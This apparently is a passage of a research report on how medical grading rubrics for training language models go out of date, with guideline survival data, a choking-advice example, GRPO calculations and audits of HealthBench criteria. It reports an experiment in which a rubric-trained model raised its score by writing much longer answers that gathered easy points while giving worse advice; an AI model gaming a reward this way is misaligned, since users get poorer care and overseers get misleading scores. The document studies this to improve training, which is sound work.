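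Changes tend to come in groups, though, so the true share is probably higher. The 140 monographs produced 630 test scenarios. If each scenario reflected a separate change, there would be 1.8 changes per monograph across the collection, or 6% of the items. Together, the two assumptions give a range of roughly 2% to 8% of items a year. The Spanish study's 8% in the first year is at the top of that range, even though the Spanish team counted new evidence and Bergamaschi and colleagues counted edits to a text.

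### Which recommendations fail first

Advice about drugs goes out of date sooner than most other advice. In the COVID-19 guidelines, median survival was 335 days for recommendations about medicines, 368 for diagnosis, 733 for patients' experience of care, 739 for running services, and 775 for other treatments, such as breathing support and rehabilitation. Recommendations on prognosis had the shortest median, 328 days, but there were only ten of them. This order fits the earlier sorting of criteria by how exposed they are to going out of date. The gap between drugs and other topics may be smaller in ordinary medicine, because hardly any disease has had as many drug trials in two years as COVID-19 did.

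The studies seem to disagree on whether recommendations with stronger evidence last longer. In cardiology, panels kept about 90% of recommendations supported by several randomized trials, 81% of those based on one trial or observational studies, and 74% of those based on expert opinion or custom, as GRADE's ratings would lead one to expect. The COVID-19 guidelines showed the reverse. Recommendations based on numerical evidence had a median survival of 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on the committee's consensus. Part of that difference arises because most of the advice on running services was based on consensus. But among treatment recommendations alone, those based on numerical evidence still had the shorter survival, 205 days against 354. In the Spanish sample, the strength of evidence made no detectable difference. New evidence affected 9 of the 51 "good practice points" (18%),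 which express the panel's own experience, and 16 of the other 62 recommendations (26%).

These results fit together because advice, like an established practice, can be overturned only if someone tests it. Advice often rests on consensus because nobody is running trials, and it can then stand for years. In 2020 and 2021, results from trials of COVID-19 drugs came out constantly, so the recommendations based on trial evidence were the ones that changed. The cardiology panels often had many years between editions, which was long enough for trials to test some of the advice that had rested on opinion.

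The amount of new research on a question predicts whether a recommendation will go out of date better than the recommendation's strength does. Of the 25 Spanish recommendations that needed updating, 18 had attracted more than the median number of new studies. A large, consistent body of evidence is also hard for one new trial to change. Among the systematic reviews, those that included more than 13 studies went out of date at about half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.55), while those whose studies disagreed with one another did so more than twice as fast (2.23).

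Much medical advice is not backed by strong evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Only 14% of the recommendations had the top level of evidence, and 46% rested on expert opinion. The share with top-level evidence did not rise over the 12 years. Cardiology has more large trials than most specialties, so other specialties are unlikely to have better-supported recommendations.

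There is less evidence on how specialties differ. Reviews in cardiovascular medicine needed updating about three times as fast as the others (hazard ratio 3.26, confidence interval 1.71 to 6.21). Unlike the counts of reversals, this comparison accounts for the number of reviews in each field, so it is evidence that heart medicine changes quickly, though the 100 reviews date from 2005 or earlier. The Spanish team found no difference among its four topics, but with only 25 failures it was unlikely to detect one.

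No feature of a review predicted whether it would need updating within two years, which is discouraging for anyone maintaining a rubric. Reviews of cardiovascular topics or conflicting studies go out of date sooner on average, but these features do not identify the 23 in 100 that need updating within two years.

### A projection for 881 criteria

Suppose that developers write 881 criteria from clinical guidelines, all in the same month. The number comes from a real rubric dataset. The simplest projection assumes a constant rate of failure, meaning that the same share of the surviving criteria fails every year. The number of valid criteria then halves with each median survival time, and after a time t

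share out of date = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ median).

The agency guidelines' median of 5.8 years implies that 11% of the criteria (1 − 0.5^(1/5.8)), or 99, would be out of date after one year. The COVID-19 median of 739 days implies 29% (1 − 0.5^(365/739)), or 255, which is about two and a half times as many. Neither median comes from a population much like a general medical rubric, since the first describes whole documents from the 1990s and the second describes advice on a new disease.

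The formula also does not match the data it was derived from. The table applies each study's constant-rate projection to the 881 criteria and compares the result with the share the researchers observed.

| Source of the survival times | 1 year, constant rate | 1 year, observed | 3 years, constant rate | 3 years, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency guidelines (median 5.8 years) | 99 | at most 88 | 265 | at most 88 |
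| Systematic reviews (median 5.5 years) | 104 | 132 | 277 | between 203 and 440 |
| Spanish recommendations (half had not failed by the end) | – | 70 | – | 165 |
| COVID-19 recommendations (median 739 days) | 255 | between 220 and 440 | 566 | more than 660 |

Assuming a constant rate of expiry produces a large error for the agency guidelines. With a median of 5.8 years, it implies that 65% of guidelines are still valid after 3.6 years, but 90% were. NICE's ordinary guidelines show the same pattern. A median of 60 months implies that 66% are valid after three years, but the analysis found about 86%. Whole guidelines seem to go out of date slowly at first and then quickly. One likely reason is that small changes accumulate until a panel judges that the whole document needs rework. Another is that NICE checked its guidelines three years after publication, and a guideline is not recorded as out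 of date until someone checks it.

The Spanish recommendations showed the opposite pattern, with the failure rate falling each year. Of those still valid at the start of each year, 8.0% failed in the first year, 6.8% in the second, 5.1% in the third and 4.3% in the fourth. With only 25 failures the decline could be chance, but any mixture of short-lived and long-lasting advice would produce it. Suppose that 200 of the 881 criteria concern fast-moving drugs and have a median lifespan of one year, while the other 681 have a median of ten. Even if each group fails at a constant rate, the whole set loses 146 criteria in the first year, 93 in the second and 65 in the third, because the short-lived criteria tend to fail first and leave a more durable set. A developer who projected the first year's losses forward would overestimate the later ones.

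Changes to the COVID-19 guidelines came in batches. Half of the recommendations were still in place on day 739 but only a quarter on day 781, so a quarter of the whole set was changed or withdrawn within six weeks. At a constant rate, that would have taken another two years. The changes were most likely this sudden because NICE withdrew whole groups of recommendations about services together. Over the full period, NICE changed or withdrew an average of 1.5 recommendations per thousand per day. At that steady rate, half of the recommendations would have been changed or withdrawn by day 448, about ten months earlier than they actually were.

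Criteria would also go out of date in groups, because many of them share a source. If 40 of the 881 criteria came from the American guideline on blood pressure, its 2025 revision would have put all 40 in doubt on the same day. The projected 99 failures a year is therefore an average, and the number could vary widely between years. A set that passes its first annual check with few errors may still lose dozens of criteria the following month. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) made a related point in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, that fixed review dates can waste money in fields that change slowly and come too late in fields that change quickly.

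A recommendation can also fail the researchers' tests without being wrong. If one recommendation in 113 changes direction in about four years, as in the Spanish sample, then about 8 of the 881 criteria would reward the opposite of current advice by the end of that time. This projection rests on a single case, and the true number could easily be several times higher. It also leaves out cases like the 57-year-old man with high blood pressure. The societies still recommend lifestyle changes for him and have changed only the threshold for adding a drug, but the criterion written for him now rewards the wrong answer.

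The projection's starting point is doubtful too, because criteria written in the same month can rest on guidelines published in different years. The share of agency guidelines still valid fell to 90% over the first 3.6 years, or about 3% a year, and then to 50% over the next 2.2 years, or about 23% a year. If all 881 criteria came from newly published guidelines that aged this way, about 25 would be out of date after a year, compared with about 207 if they all came from guidelines that were still valid but already 3.6 years old.

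## What does an out-of-date criterion do to a model trained on it?

When a criterion goes out of date, answers that follow current guidance lose points that answers with the older advice still earn. Training on those scores makes the model more likely to give the older advice. The size of this effect depends on the algorithm, the other criteria in the rubric and how likely the model already was to give each answer.

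### A choking adult

In October 2025 the American Heart Association changed its advice on helping an adult who is choking so badly that they cannot speak or cough properly. Its *2025 BLS Science Summary Table* (2025) lists the 2020 advice as repeated abdominal thrusts, also known as the Heimlich manoeuvre. The new advice is to alternate five back blows with five abdominal thrusts, starting with the back blows, until the object comes out or the person becomes unresponsive.

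No randomized trial has compared back blows with abdominal thrusts, so this is a guideline revision, not a medical reversal. The American Heart Association's *Part 7*, on adult basic life support, relies mainly on a study of 709 people with a blocked airway, in which back blows cleared the object more often than thrusts and caused fewer injuries. The chapter also cites reports of fatal injuries from thrusts, including a torn aorta and a ruptured stomach, and notes the value of matching the advice for infants and children. Harvard Health's *What's new in the latest CPR guidelines?* describes the 2025 guidelines as the first to cover choking in adults, but this conflicts with the 2020 entry in the association's table, and the association is the better authority on its own earlier advice.

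Suppose that in 2024 a physician wrote three criteria for the question "My husband is choking on a piece of steak and can't speak. What do I do?":

- +7 if the answer says to begin with abdominal thrusts
- +5 if it says to call the emergency services
- +3 if it says to start CPR should he become unresponsive

The last two criteria still match the flowchart in the American Heart Association's *Adult Foreign-Body Airway Obstruction* (2025), but the first is out of date. An answer that meets the last two scores 15/15 if it gives the old advice and 8/15 if it gives the current advice. An answer that mentions only the phone call and CPR also scores 8/15, so the rubric gives no credit for giving the current advice.

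Developers who notice the problem have several ways to respond.

| What happens to the first criterion | Old advice | Current advice | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15/15 = 1.00 | 8/15 = 0.53 | Toward thrusts first |
| Deleted | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 | None |
| Rewritten: +7 for beginning with back blows | 8/15 = 0.53 | 15/15 = 1.00 | Toward back blows first |
| Turned into a penalty: −7 for beginning with thrusts | 1/8 = 0.13 | 8/8 = 1.00 | Away from thrusts first |
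| Kept, with a new +7 for beginning with back blows | 15/22 = 0.68 | 15/22 = 0.68 | None |

Deleting the criterion stops the harm but leaves the model with whatever habit it had before. The penalty discourages the old advice, but an answer with no first aid still earns full marks. Of these changes, only rewriting the criterion gives the current advice a higher score than both the old advice and an answer with no first aid.

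The last row shows the easiest mistake to make, because a developer can add criteria from a new guideline without reading the old criteria. The two kinds of answer then get the same score, and an answer that tells the user in one place to begin with thrusts and in another to begin with back blows could score 22/22. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics during training, distinguishes flawed criteria, which developers should rewrite, from gaps in coverage, which need new criteria. An out-of-date criterion is flawed in this sense, so adding a new one beside it does not fix it.

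Whether a criterion goes out of date also depends on small differences in wording. This one did because it specified the order of the steps. If the physician had written "recommends abdominal thrusts", the current advice would meet the criterion too, since thrusts follow the back blows, and both answers would score 15/15.

### Why the number of points may not matter

It seems natural that a criterion worth 1 point should do less damage than one worth 7. In GRPO, the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, this is not always so. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out the calculation. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer receives an advantage:

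advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose eight answers to the choking question all mention the emergency services and CPR. Four begin with thrusts and score 1.00, and four begin with back blows and score 0.53. Every answer is 0.23 from the average of 0.77, so the standard deviation is also 0.23. The thrusts-first answers therefore get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the out-of-date criterion had been worth 1 point, the scores would have been 9/9 and 8/9. Each answer's distance from the average and the standard deviation would both have been 0.06, so the advantages would still have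 been +1 and −1.

Bay and Yearick worked out the general case for answers marked simply right or wrong. The same result holds for any two scores, because subtracting the average removes their level and dividing by the standard deviation removes the gap between them. If k answers out of G receive the higher score, then

advantage of the higher-scoring answers = √((G − k) ÷ k)

advantage of the lower-scoring answers = −√(k ÷ (G − k)).

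The points do not appear in either formula. If one answer among eight is thrusts-first, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A model that has mostly learned the current advice can therefore receive a strong push toward the old advice on the rare occasions when it gives that advice.

When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. An out-of-date criterion therefore has no effect on a model that always recommends back blows first. If a model always begins with thrusts, rewriting the criterion will not teach it the current advice, because the group never contains a better answer to reinforce. Most of the danger is with models that sometimes give the old advice and sometimes the current advice. If a model gives the old advice in 15% of its answers to a question,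 73% of groups of eight will contain both.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the choking example would be ±0.23 for the 7-point criterion and ±0.06 for the 1-point one. DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers all get the same reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division as a trade-off, since it gives larger advantages on questions where the answers' scores hardly differ.

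Points matter when the answers also differ in other ways. Suppose the eight answers cover all eight combinations of meeting and missing the three criteria. The four that begin with thrusts have an average advantage of +0.77, and the other four −0.77. If the out-of-date criterion were worth 1 point, these averages would be +0.17 and −0.17. So a criterion with few points has its full effect only when nothing else separates the answers. That becomes more common as training goes on, because once every answer mentions the emergency services and CPR, those criteria no longer separate them. A minor out-of-date criterion could therefore have little influence early in training and much more later. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have measured it.

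### Superseded advice in models today

Whether groups of answers contain both old and new advice depends on what the model learned earlier, especially in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Four teams have tested how often models give outdated medical advice, and some of their results are much stronger than others.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The team collected successive editions of guidelines issued by the same organisation on the same topic, had one language model extract the differences and another check them, and built 721 multiple-choice questions from the results. Each question offers the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The team asked every question with the options in three different orders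 to keep an option's position from affecting the result.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the superseded one 15.05%, and one of the two invented wrong answers 2.87%. If it had guessed at random when it did not know, it would have picked the two wrong answers together about twice as often as the superseded one. Instead it picked the superseded one about five times as often as the two combined. This may be partly because an old recommendation resembles the new one more closely than an invented answer does, but a model could also have read the old recommendation in a guideline, unlike the invented answers. Smaller models made more random errors. Llama-3.2-3B chose the superseded option 27.14% of the time and a wrong answer 15.63%.

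Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data end. They attribute this to recent guidelines having had less time to appear in other texts, which leaves fewer mentions of them in the training data. When asked for the recommendation in a particular older guideline, models reached only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. These findings suggest that a model retains old recommendations without reliably linking them to the dates when they applied.

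Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for the same problem in systematic reviews. They turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 into MedRevQA, a set of questions each answered "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Some reviews updated earlier ones, and the verdict changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that had more than one review. Those 512 questions make up a smaller set, MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while the 2019 update concluded that they may help a little.

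Eight models each matched the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. There were three possible verdicts, so a model answering at random would match the outdated one about 33% of the time. Two of the models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, also did better against the latest verdicts than against the outdated ones. Vladika and colleagues read the results as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge, but the scores are better evidence of how hard the questions were than of whether the models remember old reviews.

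Vladika and colleagues' search of OLMo's training data is more informative. The data is public, so they could count how often each review's title appears in it. The counts fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, because older reviews have had longer to spread through later papers and websites. This supports Guan and colleagues' explanation for the steady decline they found.

In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote an outdated counterpart to each of 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. They placed both versions in 4,290 short clinical scenarios and asked seven models whether they agreed. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones, and Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. Because the team invented the outdated versions,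 the models could not have learned them from old guidelines, so the results probably measure how readily the models agree with whatever advice a prompt contains.

The study by Bergamaschi and colleagues comes closest to ordinary medical use. They wrote 630 scenarios from recent changes to BMJ Best Practice and asked seven of Google's Gemini models for a full management plan for each. A language model judged whether each plan followed the revised advice, and on average 70.9% did. Letting the models search the web raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and giving them the revised monograph raised it by 15.0, about half of the shortfall. With the superseded monograph, every model did much worse than with no text. They calibrated the grading model against physicians on other scenarios, not on these, and a failure without search or a monograph could be an error unrelated to the revision.

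### What the reward adds to pretraining

These tests cannot show that rubrics cause models to give outdated advice, because pretraining on text in which older findings appear more often is enough to explain most of the results. Some of the outdated advice from commercial models could also come from graded training, but nobody outside the companies can check, because developers keep the data from later stages of training private.

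Unlike pretraining, a rubric reward only makes some of the model's own answers more likely than others, so it cannot introduce a fact that the model never produces. It can, however, make an occasional answer the usual one. For example, if pretraining leaves a model recommending thrusts first in 15% of its answers, a rubric that rewards that advice will keep raising the share as long as both kinds of answer appear, and nothing in the score offsets the increase.

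The reward can also cancel the benefit of newer pretraining data. Pretraining text from 2026 will include both the old and the new choking advice, but if the developer then reuses a rubric from 2024, training will favour the old advice. Mistakes left by pretraining should shrink with each new model, but an out-of-date criterion will reinforce the old advice in every model trained on it.

Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that later training can change which version of a recommendation a model prefers. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with preferred answers that followed current guidance. In the models they could modify, this training improved agreement with current guidance and reduced how often a model endorsed two conflicting recommendations. The algorithm does not depend on which recommendation is newer,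 so reversing the labels would presumably strengthen the old advice, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. They also note that a model trained this way could simply memorise a fixed set of recommendations, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether the change would spread to related questions.

A brief search of papers published since August 2025 found no experiment that trained a model on out-of-date rubrics and measured the effect on its advice. A direct test would need two copies of one model, trained identically except that the out-of-date criteria in one copy's rubrics had been corrected.

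The closest experiment concerns a flaw other than out-of-date criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on medical questions, using the usual sum of points across criteria as the reward. After training, the smaller model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two other language models compared the answers without seeing any rubric and preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of pairs.

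The criteria in that experiment were not out of date. The trained model learned to write answers about four times as long, in which easy points made up for a missing or buried decision. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. The experiment is still relevant because 300 training steps with a rubric reward changed the model's medical answers this much, and because the usual score improved while the answers got worse. An out-of-date criterion would be hidden in the same way if developers tested the model on rubrics as old as the ones they trained it on, because the score would rise as the model learned the old advice.

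The proposed remedy could make out-of-date criteria more harmful. It groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if an answer meets all of them, which raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. Suppose the choking rubric put the criteria on thrusts and CPR into one group and the call for help into another. An answer giving the current advice would fail the first group because of the thrusts criterion and lose the 3 points for CPR as well, so its score would drop from 8/15 to 5/15. Grouping prevents easy points from hiding a serious omission, but it also means that one wrong criterion can cost an answer the points for the correct criteria in its group.

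### Reasons the effect may be small

The other criteria in a rubric dilute the effect of an out-of-date one, but by less than its share of the points suggests. The average HealthBench question has about 11 criteria. If they carry equal points, and the answers in a group meet each of them half the time and independently, an out-of-date criterion accounts for only 9% of the points but produces an average advantage of ±0.30, nearly a third of its effect when nothing else varies. Longer rubrics are also more likely to contain an error. If four of the 11 criteria depend on current guidance and 5% of such criteria go out of date in a year, about 19% of questions will have at least one out-of-date criterion after a year.

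Real rubrics may dilute a criterion more than this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised it by 7.3. Paraphrasing an answer raised it by about 1 point. If switching from old advice to new also lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and the answers in a group varied by a standard deviation of 7 points for other reasons, the average advantage would be about ±0.06. By this measure the choking rubric, in which one criterion holds 47% of the points, is an extreme case. The experiment is little reassurance about the trained model's overall quality, though, because the reward was insensitive to good advice as well as bad.

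The effect also depends on how often training repeats a question. The GRPO runs in that experiment used 64 questions at each of 300 steps, or 19,200 in all. A run of this length on 4,000 HealthBench questions would use each question about five times. Five small updates from a single choking question would probably not change what a model says about choking in general. Dozens of questions written from the same superseded guideline would be more likely to change a model's answers, because each would push in the same direction. Rubrics with many criteria on common conditions such as high blood pressure are therefore more worrying than an isolated error. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which gives advice on writing rubrics for training, makes the similar point that a badly framed criterion misgrades an answer in a test, but systematically trains the model to repeat the mistake when used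 as a reward.

A loose grader could also protect the model. Given the criterion "says to begin with abdominal thrusts" and an answer that recommends five back blows and then five thrusts, it might see the thrusts and award the points. Suppose it does so for two of the four current answers in the group of eight. The old answers would then have an average advantage of +0.58 and the current ones −0.58, instead of +1 and −1. Loose grading of this kind is common. In the Qwen experiment, a grader from the same family as the training grader passed answers that a stricter grader failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

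Loose grading is unreliable protection against an out-of-date criterion. Shan and Shao report that smaller graders often need more explicit criteria to tell real from superficial compliance, so the developers most likely to benefit are those with the weakest graders, whose rewards are poor overall. A loose grader would weaken a corrected criterion just as much, by awarding points for back blows to answers that put them second. Its errors may also favour the old advice, since a grader can mistake recent evidence for fabrication, as GPT-4.1 did in tests by Farrow and colleagues.

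Developers often reduce the reward as a model drifts from its starting point, and this penalty could also help the model keep current advice it had already learned. In the Qwen experiment, however, a larger penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning at all.

The last protection is retrieval, where the model looks up current guidance before it answers. It helps less than one might expect. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, the 4.6-point gain from web search was less than a third of the gain from having the revised text. A single round of searching could miss a recent revision or return older pages alongside it. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, tools that let models search medical sources changed the results by −3.15% to +14.14%. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval made two of the smaller models, Ministral-8B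 and Llama-3-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice, but combining retrieval with preference training gave the best results for every model.

Retrieval also depends on the search finding current guidance. The Gemini models did poorly with superseded monographs, which shows that they tend to follow the text they are given, even when it is out of date. Nobody has tested whether current text would overcome a preference that a rubric had reinforced. If developers let a model search during training but grade it with out-of-date criteria, the model could even learn to disregard the newer guidance it finds, because answers that follow that guidance would lose points.

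## Are medical rubric datasets checked, versioned, corrected or withdrawn?

An out-of-date criterion does little harm if someone finds it before the next training run. Researchers outside OpenAI have examined HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and each time found that a few percent of the criteria were faulty or conflicted with a guideline. None of them determined when those criteria became wrong. There is no clear sign that the developers of any public rubric set have corrected or withdrawn a criterion, although for most sets the question is still open.

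### Checking criteria against guidelines

HealthBench Professional, built on clinicians' own chats, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, all written by clinicians. Shiva Kaul and Anjum Khurshid, in *Position*, sorted all 1,135 criteria by whether a guideline or similar authoritative document supports each one.

| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
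| The guideline contains nothing on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline reports a gap in evidence or no consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical (formatting, asking for context) | 150 | – |

The 881 supported criteria are the ones in the earlier projection of how many would go out of date each year.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model from Google, did most of the sorting. It first identified 150 non-clinical criteria, all of which Kaul and Khurshid checked by hand. It then compared the remaining criteria with guidelines in a series of automated steps. A criterion counted as supported only if the model could quote a passage from the guideline, word for word, that supported it. After inspecting the results, Kaul and Khurshid assumed an error rate of at most 3% and lowered their headline figure from 89% to 86%.

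That allowance hardly affects the 881 supported criteria, but it could greatly change the count of 28 contradictions. If 3% of the supported criteria really conflicted with the guideline, there would be 26 more contradictions, or 54 in total. If the model's mistakes were mainly among the 28, there might be almost no real contradictions. The 3% is also a judgement, since the paper gives no sample size for the inspection. The 28 are therefore best treated as criteria for a physician to review.

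Kaul and Khurshid argue that clinicians who write criteria fall back on guidelines and leave out much of what they know from experience. As evidence, they compare their 86% with large studies of medical practice, in which care matched guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. They were not looking for out-of-date criteria, and their argument does not depend on the age of the guideline. But age matters a great deal for the upkeep of a rubric, because a criterion that agrees with a superseded edition would also count as supported.

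Kaul and Khurshid give another example. OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions with citations, recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man based on an American cholesterol guideline from 2018. The answer relied on his LDL cholesterol and ignored his apolipoprotein B. Many researchers consider apolipoprotein B a more accurate measure of risk, and a Canadian guideline had made it a joint primary measure in 2021. The man was also three years too young for the part of the 2018 guideline that the answer used. Kaul and Khurshid criticise the reasoning, not the statin itself. But if a physician had written a criterion quoting the same passage word for word, the criterion would have passed their check, even though the passage was old and did not apply to this patient.

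Their work also gives a reason not to treat every unsupported criterion as wrong. They wrote a multiple-choice question based on a published case of a 28-year-old woman whose repeated pancreatitis cleared up after doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved use. The correct answer was that the drug is effective, with low certainty. When Gemini had only the drug's official label, it confirmed the wrong answer, "ineffective", because labels do not cover unapproved uses. When they added the case report, it chose the correct one. A single case is weak evidence for a drug, but the experiment shows how a model can go wrong by treating one document as complete. An audit that compares each criterion with a guideline has the same weakness.

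### Why a contradiction does not prove age

An audit of this kind cannot tell whether a criterion has gone out of date or was wrong when it was written. For example, a criterion that awards points for starting with abdominal thrusts conflicts with American choking advice in 2026. A physician could have written it in 2024, when it was correct, or from memory in early 2026, when it was already wrong.

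A criterion may also conflict with a guideline because it follows a different authority. European resuscitation guidelines recommended back blows first for choking years before the American ones did. If a European physician had written a criterion to that effect in 2024, an audit against American guidance that year would have flagged it. By 2026 the same criterion, unedited, would have passed. An apparent conflict may also arise because the auditor has matched the criterion with a guideline for a different kind of patient.

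To separate these cases, an auditor needs to know when the physician wrote the criterion, which edition of the guideline was in force then, and what other professional bodies advised. Kaul and Khurshid did not date their 28 contradictions, and no other audit of a medical rubric set appears to have done so.

Age could account for some, most or hardly any of the 28, and the timing of the audit does not settle which. OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, and Kaul and Khurshid examined it within months. At the rough rate of 2% to 8% of items a year, derived earlier from changes to BMJ Best Practice, 5 to 20 of the 985 clinical criteria would go out of date in three months. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all the criteria are as exposed as the advice in a clinical reference work, and some concern urgency or explanation. But clinicians may have written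 the criteria long before the release, which would have given more of them time to go out of date.

### Faults that Japanese physicians found in HealthBench

Hisada and colleagues also found faulty criteria incidentally, while adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. GPT-5.5 translated each conversation and its criteria, then drafted a Japanese version with citations to official sources. A specialist physician accepted, rewrote or deleted each item. Two other physicians then reviewed the result without knowing which wording came from the model, and a group that included physician co-authors settled whatever they flagged.

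The reviewers flagged 67 items. Roughly a third, or about 22, had faults that were already in OpenAI's English criteria. That is about 2% of the roughly 1,020 criteria they reviewed, but the true share of faulty English criteria in those conversations was probably higher, because the specialist had already repaired some before the reviewers saw them. About 5 of the flagged items had translation errors, and about 18 had problems that the model's draft had introduced. The paper gives no origin for the rest. When two language models later sorted all the changes by purpose, both classed 58 as general improvements, including about 20 medical fixes.

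These shares do not apply to HealthBench as a whole, because Hisada and colleagues chose their candidates partly by how much adaptation each one seemed to need. The kinds of fault they found are therefore more informative than the number. Only 30 of the 300 candidates looked usable with translation alone.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that contradict each other | For a breastfeeding woman on the antidepressant sertraline, +7 for suggesting a split or skipped dose, and −10 for suggesting it without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first | Without that advice, one suggestion both gains 7 points and loses 10 |
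| Points with the wrong sign | −8 for telling someone beside a patient with severe chest pain what to do as the emergency services arrive | Good emergency advice lowers the score |
| Unfinished sentence | −7 for "Uses heavily technical terms like." | The grader has to guess what the physician meant |
| One point scored twice | For leg cramps, +10 for advising immediate care if there are signs of a clot, and −10 for failing to | One piece of advice moves the total by 20 points |
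| Doubtful evidence | +5 for naming low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes of leg cramps | The score may reward a weakly supported claim |

Most of these faults are unrelated to changes in medicine. An editor could have caught the unfinished sentence or the reversed sign before OpenAI released HealthBench. Only the last kind resembles an out-of-date criterion, but there the reviewers questioned how strong the evidence was, not how old. They kept the criteria on leg cramps and added notes. Hisada and colleagues attribute none of the faults to age.

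The two language models classed 335 criteria as adapted to Japanese healthcare, and some of these may also have been out of date. If a physician replaced an American blood-pressure threshold with one from the Japanese society's 2025 guideline, both the country and the edition of the standard changed, but the classification records only the change of country. Hisada and colleagues name that guideline, and Japan's policy on catch-up HPV vaccination for 2026, as time-sensitive material in their rubrics.

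Their records also show that GPT-5.5 marked five cases for human attention, three of which involved faults in the source or the translation, such as a criterion whose points contradicted its wording. It missed criteria that duplicated each other clinically or required too much detail, all of which the physicians found. A model that works alone, as Gemini largely did for Kaul and Khurshid, may therefore be better at finding sentences that conflict with a text than at judging whether a criterion makes clinical sense.

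### Why faulty criteria go unnoticed

Such faults barely show in a benchmark's overall results. Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with the plain translation, which kept every fault in the original, and again with the revised rubrics. The average score was only 0.027 higher with the revised rubrics, and the models ranked in much the same order (Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.817, where 1 means identical).

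The individual verdicts were much less stable. In the 44 cases where the conversation had not changed, the team graded identical answers under both rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had reworded and 7.3% of those they had not. The 7.3% reflects the grader's ordinary inconsistency. One answer about chest pain correctly told a user in Japan to call 119. It scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the revised one.

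A company that only wants to know which model is best therefore has little reason to repair its criteria, because repairs would barely change the ranking. Anyone who trains on the same rubric has a much stronger reason, because training uses each answer's score, not the ranking.

OpenAI's published check on HealthBench tested the grader, GPT-4.1, rather than the criteria. OpenAI compared the model's verdicts on whether answers met a criterion with 60,896 verdicts by clinicians, and concluded that the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid reanalysed the 5,105 examples in which the criterion was that the answer contained no factual errors. The two clinicians who judged each example disagreed on 1,258 (25%). GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agreed on 3,380 (66.2%). If those unanimous verdicts are correct, the grader's accuracy on these examples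 could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on who was right about the others.

Even perfect agreement would not have exposed an out-of-date criterion. Two physicians and a grader can all correctly confirm that an answer tells the user to begin with abdominal thrusts, as the criterion requires, without having to ask whether thrusts should come first.

Farrow and colleagues planted errors in correct answers to test which errors rubrics fail to detect. The questions came from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which draws on online consultations and has machine-written criteria. An automatic check confirmed that each altered answer differed from the original only in the intended passage, and a language model judged whether the error could affect care. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3% of reviews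 they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics often gave the same score to both the correct and the altered answer to a question.

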